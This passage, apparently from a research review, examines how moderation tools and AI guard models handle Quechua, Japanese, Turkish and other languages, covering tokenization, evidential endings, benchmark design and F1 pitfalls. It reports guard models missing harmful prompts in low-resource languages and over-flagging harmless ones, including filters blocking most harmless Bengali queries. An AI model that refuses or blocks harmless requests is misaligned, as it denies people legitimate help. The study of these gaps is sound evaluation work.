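The best evidence on Quechua moderation comes from surveys and interviews. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users across four language groups for *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. The 161 Quechua respondents were mostly in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. Forty-two percent of them said platforms had removed or restricted their content, compared with 58 percent of Tamil and 22 percent of Kiswahili respondents. About 69 percent of the Quechua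 group worried about removal.

Nobody checked the removed posts, so the survey can't show how many removals were wrong. The respondents were volunteers, and most had a university degree. Among Quechua speakers who reported a removal, 32 percent thought the platform had acted for political reasons.

Interviews with Quechua speakers also revealed the opposite complaint, that platforms moderated too little. Some people posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua posts often went unmoderated. Former moderators said they left harmful Quechua posts online because the terms had no Spanish equivalents, so no written policy clearly covered them. The removal figure doesn't separate Quechua posts from Spanish ones, so platforms could be removing too many of these users' Spanish posts while overlooking harmful ones in Quechua.

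Thakur (2026), in *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, used the same survey and 15 interviews to study the abuse of women who post in Quechua or about Quechua culture. One video creator said that platforms already regulated abusive words in Spanish and English, but not in Quechua. A moderator said part of the problem was that companies wrote their policies in English, translated them into Spanish, and then asked staff to adapt them to Quechua. When a term had no equivalent, moderators had to write a report explaining why a Quechua phrase broke the same rule. She also said that hateful meaning in Indigenous languages usually lies in a whole phrase or concept, which a list of banned words can't capture.

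Thakur also collected 28,625 comments on videos by six women and faced the same shortage of tools. The abuse classifier was trained on English and Spanish examples, but about 31 percent of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua. Thakur left these out of the more cautious analysis because the classifier was unlikely to judge them well. It flagged 5.9 percent of the remaining comments as abusive. The collection included only comments that were still online, so it doesn't measure how much abuse the platforms had already removed.

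Neither study traces a moderation error to *-mi*, *-chá* or *-si*. Missing policies, too few moderators and weak classifiers could explain everything the interviewees described. Differences within Quechua could also cause errors. *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur, 2025) covers Central Quechua, Southern Quechua and the Kichwa of Ecuador and the Amazon, three branches in which linguists have described different uses of *-mi*. Yet Elswah and colleagues found that some companies expect a few moderators to handle every variety.

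Testing whether evidentials contribute would require real posts and conversations. Grzech and Bergqvist note that in languages with optional evidentials, speakers may leave them all out when a researcher asks for sample sentences, but use them constantly when somebody's reputation is at stake. Training sentences written for the purpose, like translated ones, might therefore contain few evidentials, while the accusations and quarrels that moderators judge contain many.

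## Japanese: evidential endings and how tokenizers split them

Quechua speakers can omit evidentials, but Japanese speakers normally need one when they describe someone else's feelings. *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models follow this rule and concludes that they break it because their tokenizers split some Japanese words awkwardly. If so, a guard model could have trouble with evidential endings however good its safety training is.

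### Describing someone else's feelings

| Japanese | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Watashi wa samu-i.* | I TOPIC cold-PRESENT | I feel cold. |
| *Haha wa samu-i.* (odd) | mother TOPIC cold-PRESENT | Intended: My mother feels cold. |
| *Haha wa samu-gatte iru.* | mother TOPIC cold-SHOWING.SIGNS be | My mother is showing signs of feeling cold. |
| *Haha wa samu-soo da.* | mother TOPIC cold-APPEARING be | My mother appears to feel cold. |

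A Japanese listener would look for another reading of the odd sentence, such as "I, the mother, am cold". The rule covers words for inner states, such as pain, sadness and dizziness, but not qualities that anyone can observe, so *Haha wa wakai* ("My mother is young") is fine. Novels are an exception, because a narrator can know what every character feels.

The two acceptable forms indicate slightly different evidence. *-gatte iru* describes behaviour, such as shivering, while *-soo da* describes how somebody looks. Other evidentials follow the complete word *samui*. *Samui yoo da* marks a conclusion from evidence, *samui rashii* marks a conclusion often based on what others say, and *samui soo da* marks plain hearsay. *Samusoo da* ("she looks cold") and *samui soo da* ("I hear she's cold") therefore differ by a single written character.

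The English "seems" is a hedge, but a Japanese speaker who says *samusoo da* ("seems cold") about someone else has no plain form to use instead. A detector that counted *-soo* as a hedge would penalize speakers for following the grammar. GPT-4o already hedges far more in Japanese than in English.

The ending can also be the only sign of whose feelings a message describes, since Japanese speakers often leave out the subject. *Kurushii* on its own means "I'm suffering", while *kurushisoo da* means that someone else seems to be suffering. A classifier for detecting users in distress would have to distinguish the two.

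### How a tokenizer cuts an ending

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a variant of it, as *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains. The method starts with single characters, finds the two tokens that most often appear side by side in a training text, and merges them into a new token. It repeats this step until the vocabulary is full.

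In this invented example, a tokenizer learns from 18 Japanese words. Hyphens separate the tokens, which begin as single written characters.

| Word | Meaning | Count | Start | First merge | Second merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *samusoo* | looks cold | 5 | samu-so-o | samu-so-o | samu-soo |
| *takasoo* | looks expensive | 2 | taka-so-o | taka-so-o | taka-soo |
| *kanashisoo* | looks sad | 3 | kana-shi-so-o | kana-shiso-o | kana-shiso-o |
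| *shiso* | a herb | 8 | shi-so | shiso | shiso |

The tokenizer merges *shi* and *so* first because they appear together 11 times, more than any other pair. It then merges *so* and *o*, now the most common pair with 7 occurrences, into *soo*. The evidential ending is now one token in *samusoo*, but in *kanashisoo* it is split between *shiso* and *o*. A model can still learn what that sequence means, but it can learn less from other words with the same ending.

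Real tokenizers can also split a single Japanese character. When the vocabulary has no token for a character, the tokenizer falls back on the bytes that encode it, usually three for Japanese, and the model has to predict the character in pieces. This happens less in English because English dominates the training text of most tokenizers and so fills much of their vocabularies.

### The perplexity test

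Gambardella and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 are multilingual, while Weblab, Swallow and Swallow-MS are tuned for Japanese. Each test sentence paired "I" or "my mother" with one of ten inner-state adjectives (such as "cold", "lonely" and "embarrassed") or one of ten ordinary ones (such as "young" and "tall"). The adjective had either the plain ending or *-soo*, the only evidential in the test.

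The researchers compared the sentences by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)^{-1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 100 means the model predicted the tokens about as well as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens each time. A model that has learned the rule should therefore have a higher perplexity on the odd sentences than on the acceptable ones. The table gives median perplexities in thousands.

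| Sentence type | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Weblab | Swallow | Swallow-MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, inner state, plain (odd) | 20 | 33 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Mother, inner state, *-soo* | 20 | 49 | 37 | 1,300 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| I, inner state, plain | 36 | 120 | 91 | 610 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Mother, ordinary adjective, plain | 1.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 730 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Weblab was the only model for which the odd sentences were harder to predict than all three acceptable types. It uses an unmodified English tokenizer, which lacks tokens for even some very common Japanese characters. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that this helped, because the tokenizer splits every Japanese word badly, so particular endings are not especially affected.

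Llama 3's tokenizer had trouble with only five of the ten inner-state adjectives. These five end in *-shii*, like *kanashii* ("sad"), and adding *-soo* to them triggered byte fallback. The tokenizer handled the other five well, including *samui* ("cold") and *itai* ("painful"). With only those five included, the perplexity of the *-soo* sentences fell from 37,000 to 1,300 and that of the odd sentences fell from 6,900 to 3,900, so Llama 3 now ranked the two types correctly.

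The perplexities are hard to interpret, however. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, but its perplexity on the "I feel cold" type was 120,000. Weblab's perplexities are also larger than any ordinary vocabulary. Both models did worse than random guessing on these sentences, so either short sentences without context are a poor test or something went wrong in the calculation.

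Gambardella and colleagues also treat lower perplexity as equivalent to a higher chance that the model will produce the sentence. That is true only if both sentences have the same number of tokens. For example, a plain sentence with four tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, has a perplexity of 100. A *-soo* sentence with four such tokens and a fifth with a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of only 41, although the model is slightly less likely to produce it. Weblab's apparent success could come from this effect, since *-soo* takes one more character than the plain ending.

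### The translation test

Counting what models write avoids both problems. The researchers asked the instruction-following versions of Weblab and Llama 3 to translate four sentences of the form "My mother is ...", each naming a different inner state, and sorted 100 translations of each sentence.

| Translation | Weblab: cold | Weblab: embarrassed | Weblab: lonely | Weblab: pain | Llama 3: cold | Llama 3: embarrassed | Llama 3: lonely | Llama 3: pain |
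|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 47 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Other acceptable wording | 53 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidential missing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 94 | 69 | 39 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong meaning or syntax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

Weblab used an evidential in 137 of its 400 translations and Llama 3 in 32. Weblab also produced other acceptable wordings, while Llama 3 produced none. But the translations came from only four sentences, and repeated translations of one sentence tend to be alike, so the effective sample size is closer to four than to 400.

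### Is tokenization the root cause?

The study's title names tokenization as the cause, and Llama 3's results on the two groups of adjectives are the best evidence for this. The same model processed both groups, so a lack of Japanese training text can't easily explain the difference in results. Japanese training alone can't explain Weblab's success either, because the two Swallow models were also trained on Japanese but ranked the sentences wrongly.

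The translations suggest that bad splits are not the main obstacle to using evidentials. Llama 3 splits "cold" and "pain" well but never used an evidential with either. All 32 of its evidentials came with "embarrassed" (*hazukashii*), which it splits badly. Weblab's tokenizer treats the words alike, yet the model used evidentials in 90 translations for "embarrassed" and none for "lonely", so tokenization doesn't explain its results either. Gambardella and colleagues find the mismatch with Llama 3's perplexities unsurprising, because the translation test used different prompts and retrained versions of the models. That is reasonable, but it also means that the translations can't confirm the tokenization explanation.

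The two groups of adjectives also differ in meaning. The *-shii* words mostly describe emotions, while the others include words for bodily sensations, such as "cold", "hot" and "painful". People may also write *-soo* more often with some of these words. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of tokenization from those of the amount and share of Japanese in each model's training data. Tokenization probably contributes to the errors, but the study doesn't establish it as the root cause.

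*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) has better controls. It trained models with 54 tokenizers, including Llama 3's, and kept the architecture and training corpus the same in its main comparison. In all 31 languages, including Japanese, the choice of tokenizer affected how well models predicted text more than chance differences between training runs did. The paper scores prediction per byte of text, so the number of tokens doesn't distort the comparison. It measures general prediction rather than evidentials, but its models are public, so anyone could run the Japanese sentences through them.

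### What moderation researchers report

For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 researchers and practitioners, mostly specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua, about detecting harmful content. Interviewees complained that frequency-based tokenizers suit English but split words in these languages in the wrong places. A Quechua linguist said that a tokenizer built on grammar had worked much better.

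The paper illustrates the problem of bad splits with the Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", which it divides into *rima-* ("speak"), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). This division appears to be wrong, because it splits the person ending *-nqaku* and attaches *-ku* to the evidential *-má*. Rios (2010), in *Applying Finite-State Techniques to a Native American Language*, lists *-nqaku* as the ending for "they will" and *-má* as an emphatic form of the direct evidential. A Quechua course from COERLL, a language centre at the University of Texas, also lists *-nqa* and *-nqaku* as separate person endings. The word should therefore be divided as *rima-nqaku-má*, with "definitely" coming from the evidential.

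Frequency-based tokenizers make similar mistakes. In *QuechuaTok*, Contreras (2026) tested several on *rimankichikmi* ("you all speak"), which divides into *rima-nkichik-mi*. One produced *riman-kichikmi* and another *rimanki-chikmi*, so both fused the evidential *-mi* with part of the person ending. A tokenizer with a handmade list of Quechua endings found 83 percent of the correct boundaries in 15 test words, while BPE found 7 percent. Its misses came mainly from stacked evidentials and Spanish loanwords. Translation from Spanish into Quechua also improved, from 4.2 to 7.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

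Contreras credits the better boundaries, but the new tokenizer also had a larger vocabulary and cut sentences into more pieces (18.6 on average instead of 11.4). Antall and Saha (2026) show in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* that such differences can affect scores. They built a tokenizer for Amharic, an Ethiopian language, that gives related words a shared token for their root. It beat BPE by 9.1 points out of 100 at finding names and dates in news text. A control that cut words into the same number of pieces but assigned the roots at random still beat BPE by 4.3 points. In a second version of the experiment, correct roots again added almost 5 points over random ones, but the root-based tokenizer did worse than BPE. A gain over BPE is therefore weak evidence that grammatical boundaries caused the gain.

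The interviews show that people who build moderation tools run into these problems, and give examples that an accuracy score would hide. In one, a stemmer, which reduces words to their roots, turned a sexual Tamil word common in harassment into "sprout", and the abuse went undetected. But a stemmer is not a tokenizer, and interviews can't measure how often such errors occur or how many would remain with better tokenization. Only three interviewees specialised in Quechua, and the group also blamed scarce data, poor translations and a lack of investment.

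### Tokenizers and harmful content

No published study from 2026 appears to have changed only the tokenizer in a moderation classifier. Some classifiers avoid the splitting problem by working with characters. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), newer versions of Google's Perspective do this, partly because ordinary tokenizers handle unusual spellings and mixed scripts poorly.

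Models may also recover the meaning of text that a tokenizer splits badly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that chatbots refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of training text, but only 43.9 percent in those with the least. Yet in most of the 23 languages, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, with scores above 0.85 (0.5 is guessing), so tokenization had evidently not hidden the harm. An evidential ending could be easier to lose, because it appears only once, while a request's topic usually appears in several words.

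Other studies have compared safety results with simple measures of tokenization:

- *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that Gemma-2-9B used the fewest tokens per Somali word and refused the most harmful Somali prompts. But Aya-23-8B used the second fewest and refused the least.
- *IndicSafe* (2026) found that two multilingual tokenizers could represent every character in its prompts in 12 languages, and ruled out missing characters as the source of safety differences.
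- *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found almost no correlation (0.011) between how much translation lengthened a prompt in tokens and its measure of safety differences between languages.

These results are evidence against the idea that longer token sequences make a language less safe. They tell us little about endings, because a token count doesn't show where a word is split. *Riman-kichikmi* and *rimanki-chikmi* are the same word split in different places, but both have two tokens, and neither has a separate token for *-mi*.

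## Guard models tested in many languages

Most of the tokenizer studies examined chatbots or general language models. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) tested five guard models on four sets of prompts covering 18 languages and recorded how often each model flagged a prompt as unsafe. The languages include Japanese but not Turkish or Quechua, and she did not vary hedges, boosters or evidentials. Her results can therefore show that verdicts differ between languages, but not that certainty cues cause the difference.

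### Where the four datasets came from

| Dataset | Prompts per language | Languages | Origin of the non-English prompts | Safe prompts too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 315 | 10 | Native speakers translated English prompts | No |
| XSafety | About 2,800 | 10 | Machine translation, checked by people | No |
| Aya Red-teaming | About 900 | 8 | Written separately for each language, with local harms in mind | No |
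| RTP-LX | Not given | 38 (Vajjala used 10) | People translated or adapted the prompts | Yes |

Translated prompts are meant to make the same request in every language. If a guard flags the English version and passes the Thai one, either the guard treats the languages differently or the translation changed something. Prompts written separately for each language are closer to what its speakers would type, but a guard might then score lower in Hindi than in French just because the Hindi prompts were harder.

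Many of the prompts Vajjala quotes are questions or requests, so datasets like these probably contain few rumours or accusations, where an evidential would matter most.

Three of the datasets contain only prompts labelled harmful. A program that flagged every message it received would score 100 percent on all three.

### Missed harm and false alarms

All five guards detected harm less often in some languages than in others. Vajjala presents most of her results as charts, so few exact rates are available. She lists seven MultiJail prompts that the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught in English but missed in at least one other language. It missed two of them in five languages. Javanese, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese had four misses each, and Arabic and Chinese had none. She chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often the guard misses harm.

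The two Granite Guardian models did best across languages. OpenAI's moderation service and Google's ShieldGemma did poorly, partly because they cover fewer kinds of harm. Llama Guard 3's weak results surprised Vajjala because it covers the widest range of harms. As far as she could tell, developers had trained all five guards only on English examples with safety labels. She suggests that Granite Guardian transfers better because IBM built it on a model with stronger multilingual abilities.

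Another possibility is that Granite Guardian flags more prompts whether or not they are safe, which would raise its score on any dataset without safe prompts. The RTP-LX results give this some support, because both versions flagged many safe prompts, and the gap between their accuracy on unsafe and safe prompts was much larger in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Vajjala thinks training may have over-represented harm. She concludes that all the guards over-flag, but shows results on safe prompts only for the two Granite Guardian versions.

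The toy score flagged either every Lezgian sentence or none, whereas Granite Guardian made both kinds of error in Swahili. It passed some harmful prompts that it had caught in English, and it also flagged many safe prompts. A new threshold couldn't reduce both kinds of error, so the guard would have to get better at telling harmful Swahili prompts from safe ones.

### When the label is wrong

Vajjala also argues that some of the misses aren't mistakes. MultiJail labels "Who are the people getting married?" as harmful, and XSafety does the same with a question about whether long phone use affects eyesight. In the Hindi part of Aya Red-teaming, a question about how to skin a chicken is labeled as graphic material. A guard model that passes these prompts is arguably right. Other missed prompts would be dangerous only in some contexts, or only if a chatbot gave a bad answer.

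Wrong labels can hide a gap in a guard model's accuracy between languages. Suppose that 30 of 300 prompts labelled harmful are really harmless. In English, a guard flags 243 of the 270 harmful prompts and 3 of the harmless ones. In Swahili, it flags 216 of the harmful prompts and 27 of the harmless ones. Its detection scores would be 82 percent in English and 81 percent in Swahili, although it misses more harmful prompts and flags more harmless ones in Swahili.

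*HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 errors on English benchmarks and concluded that most of its guard's apparent misses were labelling mistakes. The review judged the prompts by the developers' own safety policy, which favours a guard trained on that policy. Still, both reviews found the same kind of problem, and a miss rate can't be trusted until somebody has checked the dataset's labels.

### Training guards in more languages

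If English-only labels cause the gaps, developers could train guards on labelled examples in other languages. These examples are scarce, so most developers translate English ones.

*PolyGuard* (2025) describes a training set of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, combining real multilingual conversations with human-verified machine translations of WildGuardMix. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) puts the translated share at 77 percent. In WildGuardMix, question marks and refusals each predicted the safe label. Translation preserves refusals and usually preserves questions, so it may have carried both shortcuts into the other languages.

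Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. HaloGuard 1.0's developers describe its training data as a mix of collected and synthetic examples, but this description doesn't show how much of the non-English data was translated.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard on 13 languages and tested whether it would work in 100. They translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They averaged the model's representations to get one point per language, then used an algorithm to group the points into eight clusters. They picked one or two languages with plenty of text, such as Hindi or Finnish, from each cluster. Finally, they machine-translated an English safety dataset of about 30,000 examples into the chosen languages and trained the guard on the result.

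HaloGuard 1.0 uses the most elaborate method. Its developers had language models write harmful English prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar words. Other models then translated both into 46 languages, including Turkish and Japanese but not Quechua. For an early version, the developers had translated only the harmful prompts, and that guard rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. They responded by translating the harmless prompts too.

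### What the published scores hide

Developers seldom publish miss rates and false-alarm rates separately for each language. They usually report F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful texts the guard flags, $FP$ the number of harmless texts it flags, and $FN$ the number of harmful texts it misses. Suppose two guards each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The first misses 20 harmful texts and flags 10 harmless ones. The second misses 5 and flags 31. Both have an F1 of about 84 percent, even though the second wrongly flags about three times as many harmless texts.

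MultiJail has no prompts labelled safe, so $FP$ is zero and F1 depends only on the share of harmful prompts the guard caught. The larger CREST model's F1 of 93.3 on MultiJail implies that it missed about 13 percent of the prompts across all languages. Its 90.5 on Aya Red-teaming implies that it missed about 17 percent. Neither score measures false alarms. On XSTest, which checks whether a model rejects harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the same CREST model's F1 was only 69.8.

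The smaller HaloGuard raised false alarms on 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones. The larger version missed 7.7 percent of harmful prompts, and the paper gives its false-alarm rate as 3.5 percent in one place and 4.7 percent in another. These averages come mainly from tests in English, so they can't show whether the guard works equally well in the other 46 languages.

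Mustafa and Wu cite RabakBench, a benchmark from Singapore on which WildGuard's F1 was 78.9 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3 in Tamil. A score that low means either that the guard missed nearly all the harmful Tamil text or that nearly everything it flagged was harmless. WildGuard's developers trained it on English, so its failure in Tamil isn't surprising, but it still matters because the same people use both languages on the same platforms.

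False alarm rates can be just as extreme. Another benchmark in the review, CSRT, tested filters that block text that a language model predicts poorly, which is often true of disguised attacks. The filters blocked 87.1 percent of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9 percent of harmless queries that mixed languages.

### Does broader training solve the problem?

Bansal and Mishra's results are the best evidence that safety training might transfer between languages. The larger CREST model averaged 86.3 in English. In 11 languages absent from its safety training, it scored between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese and Slovenian). In a separate experiment, a model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly above the 85.6 of a model trained on Sindhi. If safety training transfers in this way, developers may not need labelled data for every language.

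Evidentials could transfer in the same way. If a model had already learned from ordinary Turkish text that *-mIş* often means "reportedly", it would hardly matter whether the translated safety examples contained the right endings.

But the CREST tests can't confirm this, because Bansal and Mishra machine-translated the test prompts as well as the training prompts. A guard that classified translated Sindhi well would score well on these tests even if it did badly on what Sindhi speakers write. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, an untranslated dataset that reflects local norms, scores fell to 56.8 for the larger CREST model and 69.4 for the smaller one. Bansal and Mishra accept that this illustrates the limits of translated data. The larger model did better on IndicSafe, another dataset with local safety labels, scoring 81.8 on the original Indian-language text and 84.9 on an English translation.

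### What a translated example can teach about evidentials

A translated example keeps the safety label of its English source. What it teaches about an evidential therefore depends on how the translation system chooses the ending when the English gives no clue:

- If the system always chooses the same ending, the guard never sees the alternative in its safety training and has to rely on what it learned earlier.
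- If the choice is random, the ending carries no information about the label. Its local mutual information is zero, so the guard has no reason to use it.
- If the choice follows the topic or style, an ending could become a shortcut. A system that used *-mIş* mostly for gossip would link it to whatever label gossip tends to have.

Developers want a guard to ignore evidentials when a request is dangerous however the writer learned of it, but a rumour filter that ignores them works poorly. A guard wouldn't learn the difference between making a claim and passing one on in any of the three cases, because the English source and its label don't contain that distinction.

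HaloGuard 1.0's quality checks could create a shortcut based on hedges. A second language model checks each translation of a harmful prompt and rejects it if the translator has softened the request or hedged the user's intent. The check covers only harmful prompts, since a softened harmless request is still harmless. Suppose translators add a hedge to 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones, and the check removes 80 of the hedged harmful prompts. Of the 120 hedged prompts that remain, 83 percent are harmless, compared with 52 percent of all remaining prompts. Hedges would then predict the safe label in every language where the check ran.

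These numbers are invented, and translators may add hedges too rarely for this to matter. The effect would also vary between languages. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers turned it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Anyone with access to the training data could check whether the problem exists by counting the hedges under each label.

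### Prompts about local culture

*SEA-SafeguardBench* avoids relying on machine translation alone. In this benchmark, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, compare English with Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. It has three parts:

- The general part takes 600 prompts and answers from English benchmarks. Google's system translated them, and fluent speakers corrected the results.
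- For the cultural part, people from each country chose 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them, in both English and their own language.
- The content-generation part asks for texts that encourage things people shouldn't do in a particular country. The researchers wrote these prompts in English from templates, and professionals translated them.

Four annotators judged each item in the content-generation part. They often disagreed, for example about criticism of the Thai royal family, so the researchers added a "sensitive" label for items without a clear majority.

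The researchers tested 20 models and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. A perfect score is 100. The table shows how five of the models scored on prompts. "Local" is the average over the seven Southeast Asian languages.

| Model | General: English | General: local | Cultural: English | Cultural: local | Content generation: English | Content generation: local |
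|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 92.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 89.3 | 87.5 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 84.7 | 46.0 | 32.4 |

Across all 20 models, AUPRC fell by 5.4 to 6.1 points from English to the local languages, depending on the part of the test. It was lowest in Tamil and Burmese. If a guard scored every Thai prompt lower by the same amount, its ranking of those prompts wouldn't change, and neither would its AUPRC. The gap therefore reflects a weaker ability to separate harmful from harmless text, which a new threshold for each language could not fix.

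Scores fall much more between the parts of the benchmark than between languages. Even in English, Llama Guard 4's AUPRC dropped from 92.6 on general prompts to 46.0 on content generation, which grammar can't explain because the language is the same. The researchers attribute the weak results to a poor understanding of local culture. The scoring also exaggerates the drop, because a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items. That share is half in the general part but lower in the content-generation part, which has many sensitive prompts that count as safe.

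A guard's failure on Thai posts about local customs could be mistaken for a problem with Thai grammar. Testing the guard on the same posts in English would show how much of the failure remains when the grammar changes. Tasawong and colleagues built that comparison into the benchmark, but they didn't vary hedges or evidentials within a language.

### Hate speech in 14 languages

Translated datasets also leave out much of the language people use to insult and accuse each other. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) used posts that people had written in 14 languages, including Turkish. For each of three base models, they trained a separate hate-speech classifier on each language and tested it on all 14. The table shows F1 for the newest model, Google's Gemma 4, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

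| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Best result from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92 | 83 | 83 (English and French) |
| Turkish | 92 | 67 | 70 (German) |
| Hindi | 84 | 64 | 84 (Urdu) |
| Bengali | 78 | 60 | 80 (Urdu) |
| Korean | 81 | 57 | 75 (Chinese) |
| Chinese | 86 | 59 | 71 (Korean) |
| Malay | 79 | 51 | 79 (Indonesian) |

Training on English transferred poorly to most of these languages. The English classifier had learned almost nothing useful for Malay, since its score was close to the roughly 50 expected from guessing on a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts.

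Bokaei and colleagues then looked for properties of language pairs that correlated with good transfer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Linguistic similarity had the strongest correlation (0.46), followed by overlap in the years when the posts were collected (0.35). Difference in dataset size had a weak negative correlation (−0.19).

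To measure similarity, they took a list of numbers for each language from URIEL, a database that records features of grammar and ancestry, and compared the lists $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ by the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{similarity}=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The paper doesn't list the features or mention evidentials, so it's unclear whether the measure includes them. Including them would make little difference. Two languages that shared 100 features and differed only because one also had an evidential would have a similarity of about 0.995. The correlation therefore can't show whether evidentials affect transfer.

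The measure also mixes grammar with ancestry. Related languages often share vocabulary, insults and political history, any of which could help a classifier. Some of the best transfer was between unrelated languages, such as from Indonesian to Persian and from Arabic to Urdu. For Turkish, the best source was German, which has no equivalent of the Turkish choice between the past-tense endings *-DI* and *-mIş*. This is evidence against a large role for evidentials in detecting hate speech, but it is weak because the Turkish and German datasets could be alike in other ways.

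Bokaei and colleagues read through the posts and found that explicit slurs and death wishes transferred well even between distant languages, while sarcasm and historical allusions did not. A slur is hateful whatever ending the verb has, so a test made up mostly of slurs would reveal little about evidentials. An accusation presented as hearsay would be a better test, but the researchers didn't analyze such posts separately.

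The experiment also showed that training on more languages didn't always help. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one model (Llama 3) on all 14 languages together, its score in Persian was 16 points lower than when they trained it on Persian alone. With equal amounts of data from each language, it was still 13 points lower. The balanced version used almost all of the small Persian dataset, so a loss of Persian examples can't explain the drop. Training on groups of languages that transferred well to each other worked better, raising scores in 12 of the 14 languages and leaving Turkish and Korean unchanged.

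Bansal and Mishra found the opposite when they combined distant languages. Adding Chinese to Hindi training data raised their model's average score in Indian languages from 86.3 to 87.6. One likely reason is that their examples were translations of the same English dataset, so the labels followed the same rules in both languages. The hate-speech datasets, by contrast, came from research teams that defined hate differently. A guard that has to learn from evidentials would need consistent labels on natural language. Translation makes the language unnatural, and the labels on native posts may conflict.

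### Does any benchmark vary certainty cues?

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of them about safety. They scored each from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, including native data, local categories of harm, results for each language, and false alarms. None of the nine concerns how certain a writer sounds or how the writer knows something. No benchmark they describe appears to change such cues while keeping the content fixed, but they weren't looking for this and could have missed a small test of it.

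The closest dimension covers dialects and the mixing of languages. Its average across the 27 safety benchmarks was 0.44, the lowest of any dimension, and 18 of them scored zero. A second reviewer who rescored 12 benchmarks gave exactly the same mark 51 percent of the time, so the scoring is only moderately reliable. A few benchmarks in the review do test the form of a message as well as its content. IndoSafety, for example, found that chatbots that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian.

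A similar benchmark could compare *-DI* with *-mIş*, or Quechua *-mi* with *-si*. Few existing datasets could serve as a starting point. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies and found Indo-European languages in 84.6 percent of the datasets, but Turkic languages in fewer than 11 percent. Many of the datasets were automatic translations that no human had checked. According to Mustafa and Wu, safety evaluations still largely leave out the Indigenous languages of the Americas, where evidentials are widespread.

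## The MultiJail benchmark: separating the causes of failure

Vajjala's tests show that safety results differ between languages, but a failure rate alone doesn't explain why. A chatbot might give more unsafe answers in Swahili because it learned from little Swahili text, because the test prompts are poor translations, or because Swahili speakers would describe the same harm differently. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses a method from educational testing to separate some of these causes.

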